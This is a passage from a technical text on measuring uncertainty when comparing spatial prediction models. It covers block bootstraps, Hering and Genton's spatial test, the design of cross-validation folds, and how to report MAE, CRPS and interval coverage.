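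Castruccio also specified a second set of intervals in advance. For these he divided each day's cells into 10 blocks of neighbours, resampled the 9,830 blocks, and divided the model's score on each resample by the reference's score on the original test set. These intervals were wider, and 45 of the differences resolved under the whole-day intervals were no longer resolved, although none changed direction. These 45 included several of the diffusion model's leads and deficits of 1 or 2%.

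These intervals are wider because they are unpaired. A resample with many storms raises the model's score while the reference's score stays fixed, so the ratio varies with the weather as well as with the quality of the model. Resampling blocks probably narrows the intervals, since a large storm can cover several blocks that the bootstrap treats as separate. The 45 changes are therefore weak evidence against the original findings. When both models' predictions are available, the whole-day intervals are better for comparing them, though the reservation about consecutive days still applies.

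The number of comparisons is another reason to be careful with small leads. Castruccio made 144 comparisons, testing six methods against a reference on four scores, with three archive lengths and two network densities. If all the methods were equally good, about seven of the 95% intervals would exclude a tie by chance. He limited this problem by writing down four expected conclusions before he opened the test data. Another option is Holm's procedure, which *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* applies to its 20 tests. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

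Resampling days also keeps each trained model fixed, so it does not capture variation between training runs. A 2% lead over 983 days could be real for one trained network and still disappear after retraining. Training the network five times with different seeds and scoring every version on all the days would show whether the lead is larger than the differences between training runs. A simulation study that refits each model to every field needs no extra runs, because each refit can use a new seed, and the paired differences will then include variation between both fields and training runs.

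## Measuring uncertainty with a single test field

The satellite comparison had 42,740 test pixels but only one temperature field, and the Swiss contest had only one day of rain. With no other fields or days to compare, an analyst has to estimate the uncertainty of a score from how the errors vary across the map.

### The effective number of sites

The formula given earlier for correlated scores, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), also applies to the differences between two models' scores at n test locations. Here r is the average correlation between the differences at pairs of locations, and the result is called the effective number of sites. With 1,000 locations and an average correlation of only 0.01, the effective number of sites is about 91. The variance of the mean difference is then 11 times what it would be for independent locations, so a standard error calculated without the correlation would be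 3.3 times too small.

Adding more locations within the same region hardly helps. With 10,000 locations and the same average correlation, the effective number is 99, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is 100 here. A larger region helps because more pairs of locations are far apart, which lowers the average correlation.

An average correlation as small as 0.01 can come from strong correlation between nearby locations. For example, if the correlation at a distance of h km is e^(−h/10), it is 0.37 at 10 km and 0.05 at 30 km, but it averages about 0.01 over all pairs of locations in a square 240 km across.

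### Hering and Genton's test

To avoid this correlation, researchers comparing spatial predictions had sometimes discarded data until the remaining locations were far enough apart to treat as independent. In her 2009 dissertation, *Space-time Forecasting and Evaluation of Wind Speed with Statistical Tests*, Amanda Hering developed a test that allows for the correlation. She and her supervisor, Marc Genton, published the test in 2011.

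The test adapts the Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for correlation between nearby times. With many days of data, an analyst can add up each day's scores over the map and apply the original test to the daily totals, as *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) does for Italy. With only one map, the adapted test allows for correlation between nearby locations instead.

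The analyst first makes a map of the score differences and removes any large-scale trend from it. The next step is to estimate the covariance C(h) between differences at locations a distance h apart. The variance of the mean difference is then

(1/n²) ΣΣ C(hᵢⱼ),

where hᵢⱼ is the distance between locations i and j, and the sum includes each location paired with itself. Dividing the mean difference by the square root of this variance gives the test statistic. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Dividing C(0) by the variance of the mean gives the effective number of sites.

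The test estimates C(h) from the variogram, which depends on the differences between pairs of values and doesn't require the mean. C(h) can also be estimated by multiplying the deviations from the mean at pairs of locations and averaging the products for each distance, but putting these averages straight into the formula always gives a variance of zero for the mean. For differences of 1, 2 and 6, for example, the deviations from the mean are −2, −1 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, and the products of different deviations, counted in both orders, add up to −14, so the total is zero. Fitting a smooth curve to the products at short distances avoids an answer of exactly zero, but Hering found that the result was still too low on average.

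The two models' errors don't have to be normal or have a mean of zero, and they can be correlated with each other. But after the trend is removed, the covariance must depend only on distance, and it must fade over a distance much shorter than the width of the map. The test compares only the models' average performance over the region. If one model is better in the west and the other is better by the same amount in the east, the test should find no difference.

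The same procedure can test a difference in MAE or in CRPS, because it needs only one score per model at each location, either the absolute error or the CRPS value. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) states the original Diebold–Mariano test for any proper scoring rule, and *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) lists the CRPS among the losses it can use. The analyst should fit a separate variogram for each score, since the two maps of differences can have different correlations. The R documentation page *lossdiff* describes a ready-made version that accepts any loss function.

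### How well the test works

Hering simulated pairs of equally accurate models on square grids, with 2,500 datasets for each setting, and counted how often the test wrongly found a difference at the 5% level. The table gives these rates for absolute error when the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The range is the distance at which the spatial correlation of the errors falls to 5%.

| Test locations | Grid | Range of 3 cells | Range of 9 cells | Range of 3 cells, trend removed | Range of 9 cells, trend removed |
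|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| 40 | 10 × 10 | 4.8% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| 160 | 20 × 20 | 4.4% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 20.6% |

The rate stayed close to 5% when the true variance replaced the estimate, so most of the excess comes from estimating the variance. The test works well when the correlation range is short. With a range of nine cells, it finds too many differences on the smallest grid but is nearly right on the larger ones if the analyst doesn't remove a trend.

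These simulations contained no trend, so removing one meant fitting a flexible surface to ordinary correlated variation, and the variance left over was too small. Leaving in a real trend makes the variance too large. When one model's errors had a steep gradient across the map, the test almost never detected the difference between the models unless Hering removed the trend first. With a single map, it can be impossible to tell whether a slope in the score differences is a lasting trend or a chance result of correlation.

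The simulations covered squared and absolute errors but not the CRPS. When predictive distributions are narrow, the CRPS is close to the absolute error, so the test probably behaves similarly. Scores tend to be less correlated than the errors they are computed from. If the errors at two locations are normal with mean zero and a correlation of 0.5, their squares have a correlation of 0.25 and their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.22.

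Hering also applied the test to average wind speeds at 46 stations in Oklahoma on 10 September 2008. One model predicted each station's wind from its own past and had a mean squared error of 5.29. A spatial model that used only position and elevation had 4.01, and one that also used temperature, pressure, humidity and dew point had 2.51.

| Comparison | Difference in mean squared error | Standard error | p-value |
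|---|---|---|---|
| station history and simple spatial model | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| station history and fuller spatial model | 2.77 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| simple and fuller spatial models | 1.50 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The simple spatial model's error was 24% lower than that of the station histories, but the difference was not significant. The standard errors differ by a factor of three even though all the comparisons use the same stations, so the smallest difference the test can detect depends on more than the number of stations. The smallest standard error may be too low, because each comparison involved removing a flexible trend.

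*Testing competing precipitation forecasts accurately and efficiently* applies the test to rainfall forecasts. Even with a valid test, location-by-location scores penalise a misplaced storm twice, so the paper introduces two losses that account for displacement. One is based on distance maps and the other on warping one image to fit another.

### The spatial block bootstrap

Castruccio estimated uncertainty on the past contests with a spatial block bootstrap, which doesn't require a model of the correlation. It has four steps:

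1. Divide the test locations into 50 compact blocks by k-means clustering, which places 50 centres on the map and assigns each location to the nearest one, moving the centres until the blocks settle.
2. Draw 50 blocks at random with replacement and pool their locations. Some blocks appear several times, and about 18 don't appear at all.
3. Compute the model's score on the pooled locations and divide it by the score of the model it is being compared with.
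4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the ratios.

Drawing whole blocks keeps the errors of neighbouring locations together, as drawing whole days did for the Alpine rain.

The original teams' predictions are not public, so Castruccio could not recompute their scores on each resample. He instead divided his resampled scores by the winner's fixed published score, and calls the result a marginal interval. For two of his own entries, he could score both on the same resamples and get a paired interval. If both scores vary equally between resamples, the paired interval is narrower when their correlation is above 0.5. The correlation between competing models' scores is usually well above 0.5, for the same reason that pairing helps with replicates.

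Pairing made a large difference on one of the non-Gaussian KAUST fields. The marginal interval for the Vecchia Gaussian process ran from 21.5% below the winner's RMSE to 31.7% above it, but a paired interval was narrow enough to separate that process from a neural network with kriged residuals, whose RMSE was only about 4% higher.

### Which margins were resolved

Castruccio compared his best entry with the best original entry on 29 leaderboards, each for one test field and one score.

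On 27 of the 29, the 95% interval included a tie, so it was unclear which model was better. One exception was the first variable of a two-variable KAUST field, where kriging with a varying mean had an RMSE 2.0% below the winner's. The other was the smoothest noise-free field in the first KAUST contest, where the original winner beat the best new entry by 3.7%.

His best entry also had a lower score than the winner on five other leaderboards. Four were for simulated fields, where the margin was at most 0.03%, and he counts these as ties. The fifth was for the satellite field, where his graph neural network's RMSE was 8.7% below the best published one. This was his largest lead on any leaderboard, but the interval for it just includes zero.

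Two models may differ in accuracy even when the interval for the margin between them includes zero. On a KAUST field with a varying mean, the best new entry was 1.0% behind the winner, with an interval from 0.4% ahead to 2.4% behind. Castruccio thinks the gap is probably real, because paired intervals between his own entries on that field extend only about 0.5% either way. He asks organisers to release the teams' predictions so that others can make paired comparisons.

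### The number of blocks

A close result can depend on how many blocks the analyst uses. Castruccio repeated the calculation with 25, 50 and 100 blocks, using 100,000 resamples each time. Negative values in the table mean that the new entry had a lower error than the original winner. The last column is the typical width of the 50 blocks divided by the distance at which the correlation between errors falls below 0.1.

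| Field | Margin | 25 blocks | 50 blocks | 100 blocks | Block width ÷ correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rainfall | +1.0% | −16.9 to +17.8% | −15.3 to +18.2% | −13.4 to +15.5% | 1.2 |
| German radiation, routine | +0.1% | −13.1 to +14.8% | −11.5 to +13.3% | −9.6 to +10.7% | 3.3 |
| German radiation, emergency | +1.9% | −34.3 to +49.3% | −26.1 to +37.7% | −25.2 to +38.3% | 4.0 |
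| satellite temperature | −8.7% | −19.7 to +1.7% | −17.9 to +0.5% | −15.7 to −1.6% | 1.0 |
| KAUST, two variables | −2.0% | −4.0 to +0.01% | −3.9 to −0.24% | −4.0 to −0.01% | at least 10 |
| KAUST, smoothest noise-free | +3.7% | +0.4 to +7.2% | +0.1 to +7.5% | +0.2 to +7.4% | at least 10 |

On the satellite field, the graph network's lead is distinguishable from zero only with 100 blocks, the least trustworthy choice. The bootstrap treats blocks as independent, so they should be wider than the distance over which errors are correlated. With 50 blocks, the block width is about equal to that distance. Doubling the number to 100 halves each block's area and reduces its width by about 30%, making it narrower than the correlation distance. A large error then spreads over several blocks, and the bootstrap counts it as several independent errors, which makes the interval too narrow.

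Using 25 blocks instead of 50 gives a rougher estimate of the variation. The usual small-sample correction would widen the 25-block interval by about 7%, making it even less likely that the lead is resolved. Resampling whole cloud gaps would be more natural, but one of the 563 gaps holds most of the test pixels.

The KAUST lead of 2.0% is also fragile, although its blocks are easily wide enough. The upper limit of its interval is within a quarter of a percentage point of zero for every number of blocks, and the lead is not resolved at the 99% level. The lead also depends on using the second variable as an input, which Castruccio made available to all his methods only after seeing test scores without it. The winner's lead on the smoothest field is firmer, since all three intervals exclude zero.

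Economists face a similar choice when they decide how many days or quarters of correlation to include. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) compare professional forecasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The difference is significant under the standard Diebold–Mariano test, with a statistic of 2.79, but not under versions designed for short samples. One of these versions splits the series into five blocks, averages the score differences in each and applies an ordinary t-test to the five averages, which gives a statistic of 2.15, below the threshold of 2.78. An analyst could do the same with five large regions of a map as a rough check, although with so few values the test would miss many real differences.

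### How much information the test fields contain

The width of an interval gives a rough idea of the effective number of sites. With N independent normal errors, the standard error of the RMSE is about 1/√(2N) times the RMSE. The graph network's 50-block interval implies a standard error of about 5%, which corresponds to roughly 190 independent errors. By this measure, the satellite's 42,740 test pixels include more than 200 for each independent error.

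On one of the noisy KAUST fields, by contrast, the interval extends about 1.1% either side of the winner's score with 50 blocks, and about 1.4% with 100. It would be 1.4% for 10,000 independent normal errors, so the 10,000 test locations give about as much information as independent ones would. They are scattered among 90,000 observations, and the remaining errors are largely measurement noise. The satellite pixels lie in large gaps, where a model can be wrong in the same direction over a whole region. For example, the best entry of every type predicted temperatures that were too low in the hot northern gap.

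Heavy tails, like correlation, can make intervals wide. On the more strongly non-Gaussian KAUST field, the interval extends more than 50% either side of the winner's RMSE, even though the errors are hardly correlated beyond neighbouring test locations. The field's tails are so heavy that a few extreme values dominate the squared error.

In the German emergency data, the seven test stations in the simulated release fall in only three of the 50 blocks. About 5% of resamples contain none of those blocks, so they measure the score on a day without a release. With 25 blocks, the seven stations fall in two blocks, and 12% of resamples contain neither. Choosing different blocks cannot make up for having only one release.

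### What one field cannot show

Like the whole-day intervals for the Alpine rain, these intervals keep each fitted model fixed, so they leave out the variation between training runs. They also leave out the variation between maps, since they cover only how the results would vary with other test locations on the same map.

Coroneo and Iacone's warning about long-lasting dependence also applies to maps. If the correlation extends over much of the map, adding locations does not make the average score difference converge to its true value, because the new locations share the errors of the old ones.

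The simulated version of the satellite data, which has nearly the same gaps, shows how much a ranking can change with the field. The graph network had the lowest RMSE on the real image but would have come tenth on the simulated data. TabICL and kriging with a varying mean, the next two on the real image, would have come sixth and seventh. Resampling blocks of the real image could not have revealed these changes, because every resample contains temperatures from the same day.

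The same limit applies to the CRPS. On the real image, the graph network has a lower MAE than TabICL but a higher CRPS. Paired intervals for both scores could show whether this difference in ranking would hold at other test locations on the same image. More images would be needed to tell whether it is typical of the two models.

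## Choosing test locations and presenting both scores

Even on a single field, both scores depend on which locations the organiser hides. Suppose one model has an MAE of 1.0 °C near the stations and 3.0 °C far from them, and another has 1.2 °C and 2.5 °C. If a tenth of the test locations are far from a station, the first model has the lower overall MAE, at 1.20 °C against 1.33 °C. If half are far from a station, the second model has the lower MAE, at 1.85 °C against 2.00 °C. The ranking reverses when the share of distant locations passes 29%. When the errors are normal and both models predict the right spread, the expected CRPS is 0.71 times the expected absolute error at every location, so the CRPS ranking reverses at the same share.

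### Distance from the observations

On the satellite image, more than half of the test pixels were within three grid cells of an observed pixel. At those distances, Castruccio found four to seven entries within 5% of the best RMSE, including kriging, neural networks and pretrained models. At pixels eight or more cells away, no other entry came within 5% of the best. The graph neural network was the most accurate deep inside the gaps but the least accurate of the leading entries near the observations.

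Distance alone doesn't explain this, because eight entries were within 5% of the best at the same distances on the simulated field, which had nearly the same gaps. The simulated field is more regular than the real temperatures. It has the same mean and the same kind of correlation everywhere, so what a model learns near the observations also holds in the gaps.

Coverage also depends on the test locations. On the satellite image, the 90% intervals of every family of methods contained fewer than 90% of the readings. On the 27 leaderboards with test locations scattered among the observations, most families typically had coverage of 90 to 93%. The leaderboards used different fields, but on the simulated version of the image, every family except kriging and Gaussian processes again had intervals that were too narrow. A model can therefore look calibrated at scattered test locations when its intervals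 would be too narrow in a large gap.

Castruccio recommends placing a substantial share of the test locations far from the data. In *A Common Task Framework (CTF) for objective comparison of spatial prediction methodologies*, Wikle, Cressie and colleagues recommend several datasets, with observations at random locations, on a regular grid, and in clusters with large gaps between them. If the model is for one particular map, the best test distances are those at which it will have to predict.

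### Matching the folds to the task

Most modellers have no separate test set, so they use cross-validation. If they divide the stations into random groups, called folds, most hidden stations still have close neighbours in the training data. If the stations are clustered around cities and the map covers the whole country, most of the map has no stations nearby, and the scores look too good. Spatial cross-validation hides whole blocks of neighbouring stations, or removes all training stations within some distance of the hidden one. This can make the test harder than predicting the actual map.

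In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* (2022), Milà, Mateu and colleagues proposed matching the distances instead. The method hides one station at a time. The modeller measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest station, and how far each hidden station is from its nearest training station. Where necessary, the method also leaves out some of the hidden station's neighbours. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), the aim is to give the two sets of distances the same distribution.

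Castruccio used this idea to choose between fold designs. His measure of mismatch sorts both sets of distances, averages the differences between corresponding values, and divides by the map's mean distance. If the hidden stations are 1, 2 and 3 km from the training data and places on the map are 2, 4 and 9 km away, the differences are 1, 2 and 6 km, which average 3 km. The map's mean distance is 5 km, so the mismatch is 0.6.

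On the satellite image, folds shaped like clouds matched best, with a mismatch of 0.14, compared with 0.84 for random folds and 8.0 for blocks made by k-means clustering. Each cloud-shaped fold hid the observed pixels under a randomly shifted and flipped copy of the real cloud mask. Random folds matched best in the Swiss, German and KAUST contests, where the test locations were scattered.

With the cloud-shaped folds, the cross-validation ranking of 28 models by RMSE had a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on the test pixels. In an earlier run with k-means blocks, the correlation was −0.35 across 19 models, so models that did well in cross-validation tended to do worse on the test pixels. The two runs also differed in other ways, so the folds may not explain the whole change.

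Errors on the matched folds were still typically 21% lower than the test errors, and two forms of kriging scored better on these folds than the three entries that did best on the test pixels. On the Swiss rainfall, the correlation was only 0.07, even though random folds matched the distances well. A hundred stations are probably too few to rank models whose errors differ by a few percent.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

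The choice of folds can greatly change how good a map appears. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the share of variance explained ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the evaluation method.

Supporters of spatial cross-validation argue that test data should be independent of the training data, and therefore farther from it than the range of the spatial correlation. In an early review, Roberts and colleagues (2017) recommended splitting spatially correlated data into blocks, but warned that this can force a model to extrapolate and so overstate the error of interpolation.

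Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that test locations need not be independent of the training data. They define a map's accuracy as an average over all its cells, some of which are close to training data, so a test that excludes those cells does not measure the accuracy of the whole map. They prefer probability sampling, in which every cell has a known chance of selection. The simplest version draws new test cells at random and gives an unbiased estimate, however strongly neighbouring cells are correlated.

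They tested this on a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, about 930 by 1,640 km, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest and compared several estimates of its RMSE with the actual value over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training cells.

| Method of evaluation | Training cells evenly spaced or random | Training cells clustered |
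|---|---|---|
| new random sample of 500 cells | unbiased | unbiased |
| random folds | nearly unbiased | error too low |
| spatial blocks | error too high | error too high |
| excluding training cells within 350 km | error far too high | error far too high |

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more designs, one moderately clustered and one in which the model had to predict a new region. They agree that only a probability sample guarantees an unbiased estimate, but such samples are often unavailable, for example when the data come from a large public database. They therefore match the distances when making folds. The resulting folds resemble random folds when the training cells are scattered and blocks when the cells are clustered.

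In simulations by Linnenbrink and colleagues, matched folds gave reliable error estimates in every design except the new region. There, even matched folds and blocks underestimated the error, because the new region had conditions that the training data lacked. They recommend limiting both the map and its stated accuracy to places where conditions resemble those in the training data.

Matching distances can also leave the score biased when stations over-represent certain environmental conditions. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) instead weight the score at each hidden station. If 80% of the hidden stations are near a training station but only 40% of the map is, each near score gets a weight of 0.5 and each far score a weight of 3. They weight scores by environmental conditions in the same way. In their simulations, distance matching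 removed the bias when the stations were clustered, but not when they over-represented one end of an environmental gradient. Weighting by both distance and conditions nearly removed the bias in both cases.

They also applied the method to nitrogen dioxide at 503 German stations, half of which are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, so the weighted estimates of RMSE were typically 15 to 35% lower than the others. Nobody knows the true error over the whole country, so this case can't show which estimate is right. The weighted result also depended heavily on a few rural stations and was only about as precise as one from 63 equally weighted stations.

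Both sides prefer a probability sample, and both find that random folds give overly optimistic error estimates for clustered data. When no such sample is available, the evidence favours matched folds or weights over using random folds or blocks in every case. The experiments measured RMSE, but the reasoning also applies to MAE and the CRPS because they too are averages over locations.

A random sample of a map also simplifies the standard error. Because the analyst draws the locations independently, the ordinary formula is valid for the average score over that map, without any allowance for correlation. The resulting standard error does not apply to other fields. The sample also has to come from the map itself. The Swiss organisers drew their stations at random from an existing network, so the scores describe the network. A random sample from a network with few mountain stations will also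 contain few of them.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps let readers see whether two models differ, on which score and where.

1. Name the primary score and the main comparison before scoring. With two scores and several groups of locations, a modeller can often find some result that favours a preferred model. MAE suits users who receive a single map, and the CRPS suits users who need probabilities. In a contest, entrants should know the choice as well, as Gneiting argues.
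2. Use the median of each predictive distribution for MAE and the mean for RMSE. Otherwise, the two scores may disagree only because of the choice of point forecast.
3. State the CRPS estimator and the number of samples or quantiles, because the wrong estimator can create or erase a small lead.
4. Add the coverage of the 90% intervals, because the CRPS penalises overconfidence only lightly. The public leaderboard of Wikle and colleagues shows this figure beside the RMSE.
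5. Give the paired difference between the models on each score, with a 95% interval from replicates or, failing that, from blocks of the map.
6. Break the results down by distance to the nearest observation, in bands chosen beforehand. Unlike selecting days with heavy rain, this doesn't reward dishonest forecasts, because the distances are known before the outcome.
7. Allow for the number of comparisons, for example with Holm's procedure. Castruccio made no such correction to the one interval that put a new entry ahead of an original winner, and he says so.
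8. Calculate percentage differences from the average scores, because averaging daily ratios can reverse the order of the models.

### A worked example

Suppose that two models, A and B, predict temperature at the same test locations on 100 independent days, and that 60% of the locations are within 10 km of a station. Both models have normal errors with mean zero. A's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C near the stations and 2.0 °C farther away, but its predictive standard deviation is 0.5 °C everywhere. B's errors have standard deviations of 1.1 °C and 2.1 °C, and its predictive standard deviations match them. The analyst has chosen the CRPS over all test locations as the primary score and calculates it with the Gaussian formula.

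All the figures in the table are invented, including the standard errors behind the intervals. The ratios come from unrounded scores.

| Measure | Test locations | Model A | Model B | A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS (°C), primary | all | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.09) |
| CRPS (°C) | within 10 km | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |
| CRPS (°C) | farther away | 1.36 | 1.18 | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) |
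| MAE (°C) | all | 1.12 | 1.20 | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) |
| MAE (°C) | within 10 km | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.06) |
| MAE (°C) | farther away | 1.60 | 1.68 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | all | 48% | 90% | |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | within 10 km | 59% | 90% | |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | farther away | 32% | 90% | |
| CRPS ÷ MAE | all | 0.82 | 0.71 | |

A reader may conclude:

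> On days like these and with this mix of test locations, model A's point forecasts are more accurate than model B's (7% lower MAE), but A's intervals are much too narrow, so B gives better predictive distributions (7% lower CRPS).

The five differences whose intervals exclude zero remain significant under Holm's procedure. The sixth interval includes zero, so the table doesn't show which model has the better CRPS near the stations.

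The result depends heavily on the test locations. If fewer than about 6% of them were more than 10 km from a station, A would have the lower expected score on both measures. Random folds of a clustered network could easily produce such a test set.

A developer might still prefer to continue with model A. Correcting its predicted spread at each location would lower its CRPS to 0.79 °C, below B's 0.85 °C, without changing its point forecasts.

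### The ratio of CRPS to MAE

To check a model's predicted spread, an analyst can compare its ratio of CRPS to MAE with 0.71, the value for a calibrated Gaussian model, and with 1, the value for a model that gives only point forecasts. The 0.71 value holds even if the spread varies between locations, as long as the model predicts the spread correctly, as model B does.

A ratio well above 0.71 suggests that the stated spread is wrong, but doesn't show whether it is too small or too large. Near the stations, model A's stated spread is half the true spread, and the ratio is 0.76. A stated spread 1.66 times the true spread would give the same ratio. Coverage distinguishes the two cases, because the 90% intervals would contain 59% of the readings in the first and over 99% in the second.

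In the comparison by Heaton and colleagues, Gapfill had a CRPS-to-MAE ratio of 0.88 on the satellite image because its prediction intervals were too narrow. The SPDE method had a ratio of 0.95 on the simulated field because its intervals were too wide. If errors are normal and unbiased, the ratio exceeds 1 only when the stated spread is more than 2.8 times the true spread.

The ratio is no use for ranking models, because a worse point forecast raises the MAE and so lowers the ratio. It also barely changes when forecasts are moderately biased, because the bias raises both scores by about the same percentage.

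For skewed data such as rain, the benchmark differs from 0.71, and the analyst can calculate it from the model's own distributions. It is half the average distance between two draws from the same distribution, divided by the average distance from a draw to that distribution's median, with both averages taken over all test locations.
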